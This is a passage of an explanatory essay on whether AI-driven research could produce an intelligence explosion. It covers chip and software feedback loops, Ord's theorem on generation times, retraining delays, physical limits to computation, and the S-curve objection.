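AI could also help build more computers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and gives very rough odds that each would accelerate on its own once AI did all the work.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training | Months, to train a new model | 50% |
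| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years, to build the factories | 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In chip technology, r has historically been about 5, which is well above the threshold of 1 even though not all of that progress came from researchers' work. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own design, doubling their number more than doubles what they can build. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 90% for the three loops combined, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

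A better chip design doesn't help a laboratory until someone makes the chips, and even then most of its computers still use older chips. If a laboratory replaces a quarter of its chips each year and the new design is twice as fast, its total computing power rises by only 25% in the first year. A software improvement, by contrast, can run on every computer the laboratory already owns.

Chip research will probably also take longer to automate. According to Forethought, much of the expertise passes from experienced engineers to apprentices inside chip companies, so AI developers can't easily get data about it. Hardware experiments also happen in the physical world, which makes them harder to check automatically. If software progress stalled for lack of computing, the hardware loops could take years to restart it. Even without those loops, the supply of AI computing has doubled about every seven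 months since 2022.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy as a set of feedback loops. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. In a separate financial loop, AI raises economic output, and some of the extra income pays for more computers and research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

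The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at just 13% of tasks automated, if automation is equal in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods and services. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

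The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between tasks, so the work that only humans can do never caps output. A thousand times as much labour on 13% of the tasks would multiply output by about 2.5. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, AI that could do 13% of research tasks would raise research output by at most 43%, however much of it there was. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity in the equations.

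### The same dispute in 2011

People argued about most of these bottlenecks long before they had any data on them. After a workshop on intelligence explosions, Sandberg asked an email discussion list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested seven factors: economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

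Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, replied to each of them:

- **Economic growth and investment:** governments and companies would pour money into any AI that came close to human level.
- **Software complexity:** if the AI found its own software too hard to improve, it could run on faster hardware instead.
- **Hardware:** if the first such AI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but the number would grow as computers got cheaper.
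- **Bandwidth:** researchers can divide most problems into parts, so the copies would seldom have to wait for each other.
- **The speed of light:** signals in the brain are so slow that electronic minds could run about a thousand times faster before this mattered.

They were right about investment, at least so far. Their reply about software, however, moves the problem to hardware, where the delays are longer.

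They were least certain about experiments. They argued mainly that laboratories in 2011 were short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit of how fast anyone could do experiments. They wrote that companies complained about research staff being scarce and expensive, not about nature being too slow. AI companies are in a different position today, since computing takes up about two thirds of their research spending. The coincidence argument gives some reason to think clever researchers could speed up experiments, but no estimate of how much.

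Loosemore and Goertzel also defended a weaker claim than most later writers. They would call it an explosion if AI reached a thousand times the human rate of discovery over a century, so a bottleneck could stretch months of progress into decades without contradicting their claim. They accepted that some experiments might be impossible to hurry, but thought it hard to know in advance which ones. For example, an engineer studying how chips form might seem to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, until someone invents a much smaller experiment that gives the same information sooner.

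## The time each round of improvement takes

An AI system can't help design its successor until it is finished itself. The growth equations leave out this delay, so in them every improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a laboratory first has to build the improvement into a system and put that system to work.

Ord compares AI self-improvement to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder each time it travels down the wire to the speaker and back through the air. If the speaker is 30 metres away, each round takes about a tenth of a second, and a smooth equation describes the rising volume well enough. Rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, long enough that a smooth equation can show a singularity that the real process can't have.

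### A condition for infinity

Ord describes the process with two sequences. Aₙ is the level of capability after n rounds, and Tₙ is the time the nth round takes. He calls Tₙ the generation time, a term biologists use for the average age of parents when their children are born. The nth round ends at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ and raises capability by Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁.

Suppose A starts at 1 and every round takes one year and adds A² to A. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. In yearly rounds, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four years. It is still finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any other rule that adds a finite amount each year.

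If the rounds get shorter, A can reach infinity. Ord's theorem is that this happens at a finite date exactly when the round times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one:

ΣTₙ is finite, and Σ(Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁) = ∞

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date.
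2. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are.
3. If the round times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds end before the date given by that total. The gains eventually carry A past any level, so A passes every level before that date.

Solomonoff's doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, meet both conditions. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ months and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the first condition because their total time grows without limit, as does the total of the doubling times in Kurzweil's equation.

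The theorem also avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale. Growth that is super-exponential in A may not be super-exponential in the logarithm of A, but if either quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does the other. Ord's exception is a measure that can become infinite when ability doesn't. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%.

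### Shorter rounds or larger gains

Ord gives two examples to show how much depends on the round times. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A.

If A starts at 1 in both processes, the first raises it to a 620-digit number in four rounds, which take just over two months. The second raises it to only about 3 in that time, and to about 70 after 50 months. But the second process reaches infinity after about 101 months, while the first never does because the times its rounds take add up to infinity.

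Anyone living through these two processes would find the first far more explosive. The theorem determines which curves reach infinity, but no one expects real progress to do that, so it is little help in estimating how much could happen in a given year. It is more useful for showing what continued acceleration requires. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, a constant percentage gain per round gives only exponential growth, and growth stays super-exponential only if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

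People who track AI progress usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = Tₙ ÷ log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

A round that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two months and quadruples it. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every three months, and successive models multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1½, then ¾, then ⅜. Capability reaches 8 times its starting level at month 6 and about 33,000 times that level after a year, and it is finite at every later date because each round still takes three months. An observer who assumed that each doubling time applied to only one doubling would add up 3 + 1½ + ¾ + … and wrongly expect infinite capability at month 6.

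OpenAI has released figures for 13 of its models on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The published data don't show whether this came from larger improvements in each model, shorter gaps between models, or both. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times directly.

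### A three-month minimum

To illustrate the effect of a minimum round time, suppose each round doubles capability and the first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. After that, the round time either keeps halving or never falls below three months.

| Round | Capability afterwards | Month it ends with no minimum | Month it ends with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
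| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |

Capability becomes infinite at month 48 if rounds have no minimum length, whereas with a minimum it is 32 times the starting level at that point and passes a thousandfold at month 63. The two versions are identical for the first 45 months, so nobody could tell them apart using data from that period. The version without a minimum soon becomes absurd, since its twentieth round would last about two minutes.

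From month 45 on, capability in the version with a three-month minimum grows exponentially. It doubles every three months, still eight times as fast as in the first round, and so grows 16-fold a year. With a one-month minimum, capability would pass a thousandfold in the middle of month 52 and then grow about 4,000-fold a year. Any minimum round time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the length of that minimum greatly affects how fast capability grows.

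Ord thinks a minimum time per round is particularly likely and a constant percentage gain per round is quite plausible. If both hold, growth would settle into a fast exponential before levelling off.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), who cite Ord, reach a more explosive result with a different model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Their model uses Chan and colleagues' growth equation but assumes that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any such delay prevents a singularity, however large r is. But if r is above 1, growth never settles into an ordinary exponential. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better about six months later, and a trillion times better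 about six months after that.

The difference comes from the gain per round. In the table, every round doubles capability. In Li and colleagues' model, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, so each three-month period brings a larger percentage gain than the one before. A long generation time keeps capability finite in both cases, but it slows progress much less if r stays above 1.

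Their proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also take effect immediately. In AI research, some improvements take effect almost at once and others take years, so it matters how much each kind can contribute.

### How long real rounds take

The shortest rounds change the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, which an AI agent can rewrite in seconds. The two hardware loops have delays of months to years. At the other extreme, Ord suggests that designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

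Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools will probably find some useful changes, but it is hard to see how it could go on improving indefinitely with the same model.

A small-scale test provides some evidence of this. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which AI agents tried to improve the training method of a small language model without human help. The best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, making about half of that progress in the first 24 hours. The agents were improving a small model, not themselves, so the test covered only part of a feedback loop. To complete the loop, a laboratory would have to show that the new methods also work for a large model, and then train one with them.

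The longest step in making a new model is usually pre-training, which took about three months for a leading model in 2025. Laboratories can improve a model without repeating pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a pre-trained model skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

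Improvements in this second stage can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A laboratory could therefore go through several rounds of improvement between one pre-training run and the next. It is unclear how far it could get before it needed a better pre-trained model.

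The time between releases can also understate the generation time. Suppose a laboratory divides its computers among three training runs, each three months long, and starts a new one every month. It will release a new model every month, but the generation time will still be at least three months, because a new model can't help design runs that have already started.

### Does retraining from scratch block an explosion?

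Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Its rough central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software quality must double about five times for research to go twice as fast. The whole cycle goes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long.

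A laboratory can halve its training time by giving up one improvement in capability. When training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory would normally train a better model in the same time, but it could instead train an equally good one in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software quality instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

Retraining causes a proportionally longer delay in faster scenarios. If research speed would otherwise double after one doubling of software quality, with retraining it would take two doublings. The argument also assumes that a laboratory can keep dividing training among its chips as the runs get shorter. If it can't, Forethought expects a much longer delay.

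Training times can't keep halving indefinitely. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to under two and a half hours, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. The argument is more convincing for the first few halvings. Going from 100 days to 25 would take two doublings of training efficiency, or about nine months at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI suddenly takes over all the research and software progress starts about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the versions with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to training. The table shows how many months software progress takes to reach infinity in the models, depending on how long it took to train the first fully capable system.

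| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first analysis. The difference depends on whether automation is gradual. Laboratories have time to shorten their training runs if AI takes over research step by step, but after a sudden takeover they start with long runs and a very fast research workforce that has to wait for those runs to finish.

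The spreadsheets may still underestimate the delay. They model a laboratory that continually trains one system, using better methods as it discovers them, so the researchers improve a little every day. A laboratory that had to train each system from scratch would get no benefit from its new methods until the next run ended. The assumption of continuous training also allows the models to reach infinity, because it sets no minimum time for a round. By Ord's theorem, a model with full retraining and a fixed minimum round time would never reach it.

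Laboratories could reduce the delay by moving to shorter training runs before AI takes over the research. Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months much more plausible if runs have already fallen to a month or less. Laboratories could also concentrate on improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools, and storing a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on less computing power. These could start helping every digital researcher almost at once. Forethought's models don't include the gains from these improvements alongside those from retraining, but Forethought says that large enough gains could allow a very fast explosion without any new training run.

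The need to retrain is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion that lasts only weeks, unless improvements of this kind turn out to be very large. It is a much weaker reason to doubt one that lasts a year or two.

### Fast progress without a singularity

Ord warns against taking comfort from the conclusion that a singularity is hard to reach. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace stayed there, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of human research, and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance.

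Long rounds could also be dangerous if the gain per round is large. Ord worries that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. In the example with a new model every three months, the fourth model is 256 times as capable as the third, and nobody would have experience with a model in between.

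## How a physical ceiling bends the curve

A minimum round time limits how fast capability can grow, but not how high. Growth stops only when the possible improvements run out, which must eventually happen because matter and energy are finite. Growth can be described as ending in a decaying exponential, meaning a quantity that shrinks by the same percentage every year. That quantity must be either the gap between capability and its ceiling or the growth rate, because if capability itself decayed, AI systems would get steadily worse.

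### What decays

Suppose the gap shrinks by a constant percentage from the start. With A for capability, A₀ for its starting level, K for the ceiling and k for a constant,

dA/dt = k(K − A), which gives A = K − (K − A₀)e^(−kt)

A cup of coffee cools to room temperature in this way. Progress is fastest on the first day and never accelerates, so the equation can at most describe the end of the process. It can't account for the roughly exponential progress that AI software has already made.

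Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, allows for both:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), which gives A = K ÷ [1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)]

While A is much smaller than K, the bracketed term on the left is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When A is close to K, the equation is almost the same as the one for the coffee, so the gap between them shrinks exponentially.

In a Gompertz curve, the percentage growth rate itself decays exponentially. If it starts at g and decays at a rate c,

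dA/dt = ge^(−ct)A, which gives A = A₀ exp[(g/c)(1 − e^(−ct))]

and A approaches a ceiling of A₀e^(g/c).

The table compares the three curves when capability starts at 1 and the ceiling is 1,000. In the first, the gap between capability and the ceiling halves every year. The other two start at a growth rate that would double capability every year if it continued. In the Gompertz curve, that rate halves about every seven years.

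| Year | Gap shrinks from the start | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 501 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 750 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 969 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 999 | 506 | 79 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 999 | 395 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 883 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves stay close for the first two years, but by year 10 one is more than six times as high as the other. The Gompertz ceiling is sensitive to how fast the growth rate decays. If the rate halved every 14 years instead of every seven, the ceiling would be a million instead of a thousand. A forecaster who slightly misjudged an early slowdown could therefore be wrong about the ceiling by a large factor.

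The percentage growth rate never rises in any of the three curves, so a model of an intelligence explosion that ends has to add the ceiling to an equation that does accelerate in this way.

### A ceiling on accelerating growth

Ord does this by subtracting a damping term that starts out negligible and eventually cancels all further growth. The damping could come from running out of possible improvements, or from the strain of managing an ever larger and more complicated system. In the second case, growth might stop far below the best system anyone could build.

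A simple example is

dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K)

With p at 1.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' figures, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches (p − 1)/p, or 28%, of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, it has almost no effect until the very end of the growth, and the percentage growth rate rises until capability has grown about 280-billion-fold.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes the limit takes effect much more gradually. In its model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.39, this happens after 28% of the doublings. With a trillionfold ceiling, software has improved only about 2,000-fold by then. So two models with the same ceiling and nearly the same initial acceleration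 differ by a factor of about a hundred million in how much software improves before progress stops accelerating.

There is little evidence to choose between them. Forethought says its assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall early because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, so in its central case acceleration ends after a sixth of the doublings.

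Ord combines a ceiling with a minimum round time, which produces four phases. Suppose that human researchers double capability every year and that the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, or about 40 doublings away. Once AI starts taking over the research, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, until doubling time reaches its minimum of one month.

1. **Human-paced exponential:** capability doubles every 12 months.
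2. **Acceleration:** the doubling time falls from 12 months to one. This takes about three years and eight months, and capability rises about 2,000-fold.
3. **Machine-paced exponential:** capability doubles every month for a little over two years, which brings it to about a seventh of the ceiling.
4. **Levelling off:** growth slows, and eventually the gap to the ceiling halves every month.

Growth is super-exponential only during the acceleration, which covers about 11 of the 40 doublings. Most of the rise comes afterwards, at a constant but very high percentage rate. If improvements become hard to find before the rounds reach their minimum length, this steady machine-paced phase will not occur, and the pace will peak and then fall.

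Nobody knows how fast the machine-paced phase could be. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests, as a theoretical maximum rather than a forecast, that effective compute might double in about a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as in recent years. Some software improvements take only a day to make and test, and a population of fruit flies, each with a tiny brain, can double within days. The flies show that computing power can multiply quickly in nature, but their brains can't run arbitrary software.

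### What the laws of physics allow

Every step of a computation changes the physical state of the computer, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change that depends on the energy available. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used this to calculate the greatest possible speed of a computer with energy E:

operations per second = 2E/πħ

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. For a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory of about 10³¹ bits. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion.

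A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Even if each of those counts as thousands of elementary operations, the kilogram of matter would still be more than 10²⁰ times faster.

Heat would stop a computer of the usual kind long before it reached these speeds. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

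minimum heat per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It exists because the laws of physics never destroy information. A bit erased from the computer's memory has to end up somewhere else, such as in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations of inputs. If a one-kilogram computer erased a bit in each of 10⁴⁰ operations a second, it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight reaching the Earth.

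Landauer's limit, however, applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, so that each state can be worked out from the one after it. Such a computer could in principle use far less energy, but it would still make errors, and removing them means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that his extreme one-kilogram computer could tolerate less than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's total output.

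The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 GPU (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A signal would take about a twenty-fifth of a second to cross a computer the size of the Earth, which would feel like about 12 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. This restricts a single large, fast mind much more than many small ones that rarely need to communicate, so the number of copies may be able to grow much further than the speed of any one copy.

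Growth might not stop even when the solar system's resources ran out. Ord points out that our galaxy has about 200 billion other stars, but that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, and that the volume controlled by a civilisation spreading at a constant speed would grow with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and after 10,000 years another 2,600. The percentage growth rate would keep falling towards zero, although there would be no fixed ceiling.

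### Chips and energy

Nearly all computer chips use a design called CMOS, and its limits are much closer than Lloyd's. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those of 2023. They add up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors, send signals along its wires, and make up for leaked current.

Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times more energy than Landauer's minimum, and even a very simple 4-bit multiplication has to switch about 30 transistors. If only switching used energy, the efficiency limit would be about four times higher. Charging the wires also takes energy, which is harder to reduce because the charge needed per centimetre of wire hardly changes when engineers shrink a chip.

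The energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, compared with every 1.5 years before then. At the slower pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Automated research could reach that point much sooner, and further gains would then need a different kind of chip.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become without reversible computing. A joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each calculation erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for the chips of 2025. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which would take 58 years at the recent pace. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) expected chips to reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that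 efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years.

The estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude is probably too high for chips that erase information, because it ignores the extra energy needed for reliability. If reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, as Ho and colleagues suggest, the room for improvement shrinks to between 4.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude.

AI could also use more energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips consumed 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude, but would require construction on an enormous scale.

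### How much better software could get

Forethought estimates how far software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up and becomes an expert. In its research note on physical limits, Forethought guessed that GPT-6, a model OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10²⁹ calculations to train. If a calculation is about equally useful in both, people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently, so AI training should be able to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for methods that are better than human learning. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 in its summary and 12 in its main text.

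In a separate study, Forethought estimates the size of a software intelligence explosion at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The estimate starts from the first AI system able to automate all AI research, which Forethought assumes takes 10²⁸ calculations to train. That is four orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, and Forethought widens this figure to a range of 2 to 6. The remaining 4 to 10 come from multiplying seven guesses.

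| Advantage over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
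| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high figures gives 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought lowers to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap.

The largest and least certain guess is the gain from more data. It rests on a finding that language models train most efficiently on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10¹⁴ connections as its parameters and assumes a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ in all. On those assumptions, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it gets, and a smaller one with more data could do as well with much less computation. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and counting what a person sees and hears as one piece of data a second is arbitrary.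 Leaving this guess out lowers the range from 4–14 to 3–9 before any correction for overlap.

Human learning may also be a misleading baseline. In a discussion below the online essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, its writer, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suggests that evolution may have already done most of the training, so that a child only has to fine-tune the result. If so, the figure of 10²⁴ calculations leaves out most of the training, and an AI system that starts from nothing might never become that efficient. This would be less of a problem for a system that starts from an already trained model.

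The largest improvement that Forethought could point to was about a hundredfold cut, over three years, in the computation needed to match OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Six orders of magnitude would be 10,000 times more than that, and 16 would be far beyond anything in the history of AI. Such gains may still be possible, since researchers have been improving language models for only a few years, but almost no evidence supports the upper half of the range.

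These estimates also apply mainly to making AI more capable with the same amount of computation. They don't mean that today's models could eventually run on a trillionth of the computing power. No software could make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. In the growth equation, better software supplies more researchers by reducing the computing power each copy needs. Those reductions might end long before capability reaches its limit, and further acceleration would then depend on each researcher becoming better.

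Training data could impose a lower ceiling on some skills than on others. Ord notes that existing data contain little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. An AI system could therefore be far better than any human at mathematics and still be mediocre at skills with little training data. Even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, so an intelligence explosion need not end in anything like omniscience.

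By Forethought's totals, effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips also powered from Earth, and 32 with all the Sun's energy. These totals don't allow for regulation or other human obstacles. But a trillionfold rise in effective compute doesn't make a system a trillion times as intelligent. According to Forethought, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold increase. If that continued, 12 orders of magnitude would bring four more steps of the same size.

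### How much the height of the ceiling matters

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The table shows how long software would then take to reach ceilings of different heights. It also shows the times if no doubling can take less than a month, and if every doubling takes 4.5 months. For simplicity, it ignores any slowing near the ceiling.

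| Height of the ceiling | Doublings keep getting shorter | One-month minimum | Steady doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 11 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Thousandfold | 17.7 months | 19 months | 45 months |
| Millionfold | 18.9 months | 29 months | 90 months |
| Ten-trillion-fold | 19.0 months | 52 months | 194 months |

If the doublings keep getting shorter, raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to ten-trillion-fold adds only about 1.3 months to the time needed to reach it. The same change adds almost three years if no doubling can take less than a month.

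Whether a physical ceiling prevents an intelligence explosion depends on roughly how high it is. A ceiling as low as tenfold would largely rule one out, because the process would end before it sped up much. But a thousandfold ceiling would still allow almost four years' worth of software progress, measured at the starting pace, within a year and a half.

For the same reason, a model that heads towards infinity can be useful even though it must eventually fail. Ord points out that such a model might be accurate only briefly, but over a very large range of capabilities. In the first column of the table, ten of the 13 orders of magnitude come in the last month and a third.

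### The S-curve objection

A common objection to the intelligence explosion is that exponential growth always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) estimates how much growth remains. He calculates that when a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. He argues that Kurzweil's technological trends were at about this point, still looking exponential but starting to have a serious effect on society. From this and three historical examples, he concludes that the trends could grow only about 7 to 14 times more.

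The mathematics doesn't support this upper limit. If a curve still looks exponential, it is probably below about 13% of its ceiling, but it could be at 1% or a billionth. The shape therefore shows only the minimum growth that remains. To get a maximum, Modis assumes that something can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth, just as a tree seedling less than a tenth of its final height is easily eaten or trampled. Computer chips are a counterexample. Personal computers were changing office work in the early 1990s, when a leading processor had about 3 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the 114 billion that the best circuits had in 2022.

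His forecasts show how hard it is to locate a ceiling. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most another eightfold. Intel's leading processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, and by 2022 the best circuits had almost forty times as many. In another of his examples, the total oil extracted in America since 1859 closely fitted an S-curve. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale, and yearly production rose above its 1970 peak.

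Modis was right that the growth of chips was slowing, and pointed out that the doubling time in Moore's law had already gone from one year to two. The usual reply is that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book about accelerating technology, presents this as a series of overlapping S-curves. Modis answers that the whole series must follow a larger S-curve. That is true if resources are finite, but it leaves open where the larger curve bends.

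In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that even Kurzweil accepts that exponentials turn into S-curves. Kurzweil expects present trends to continue more or less until they reach fundamental physical limits, but Aaronson is much less optimistic. A technology can stall far from those limits because nobody finds the next idea or is willing to pay for it.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* accepts that the important question is when the curve flattens, and predicts it will flatten at roughly the level of human knowledge. It argues that chips and algorithms are approaching their limits, and that AI developers already use much of the best written material. Without new data, more computing power and better algorithms would "only give us the current models faster, not better". New knowledge requires experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter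 is.

One commenter agreed that progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. People learn from much less data than language models do, so better learning algorithms must be possible. People are also unlikely to be near the limit, since neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. The essayist conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest part of the case.

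The shortage of data is a better reason to expect the curve to bend. But it matters much less in mathematics and programming, where AI systems can generate their own training data, than in biology or economics, where a good test may take months or years.

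## What AI companies' own research shows so far

AI research involves a great deal of programming, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of it their own systems do. Most measure the amount of work, but the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI improves.

### What the companies count

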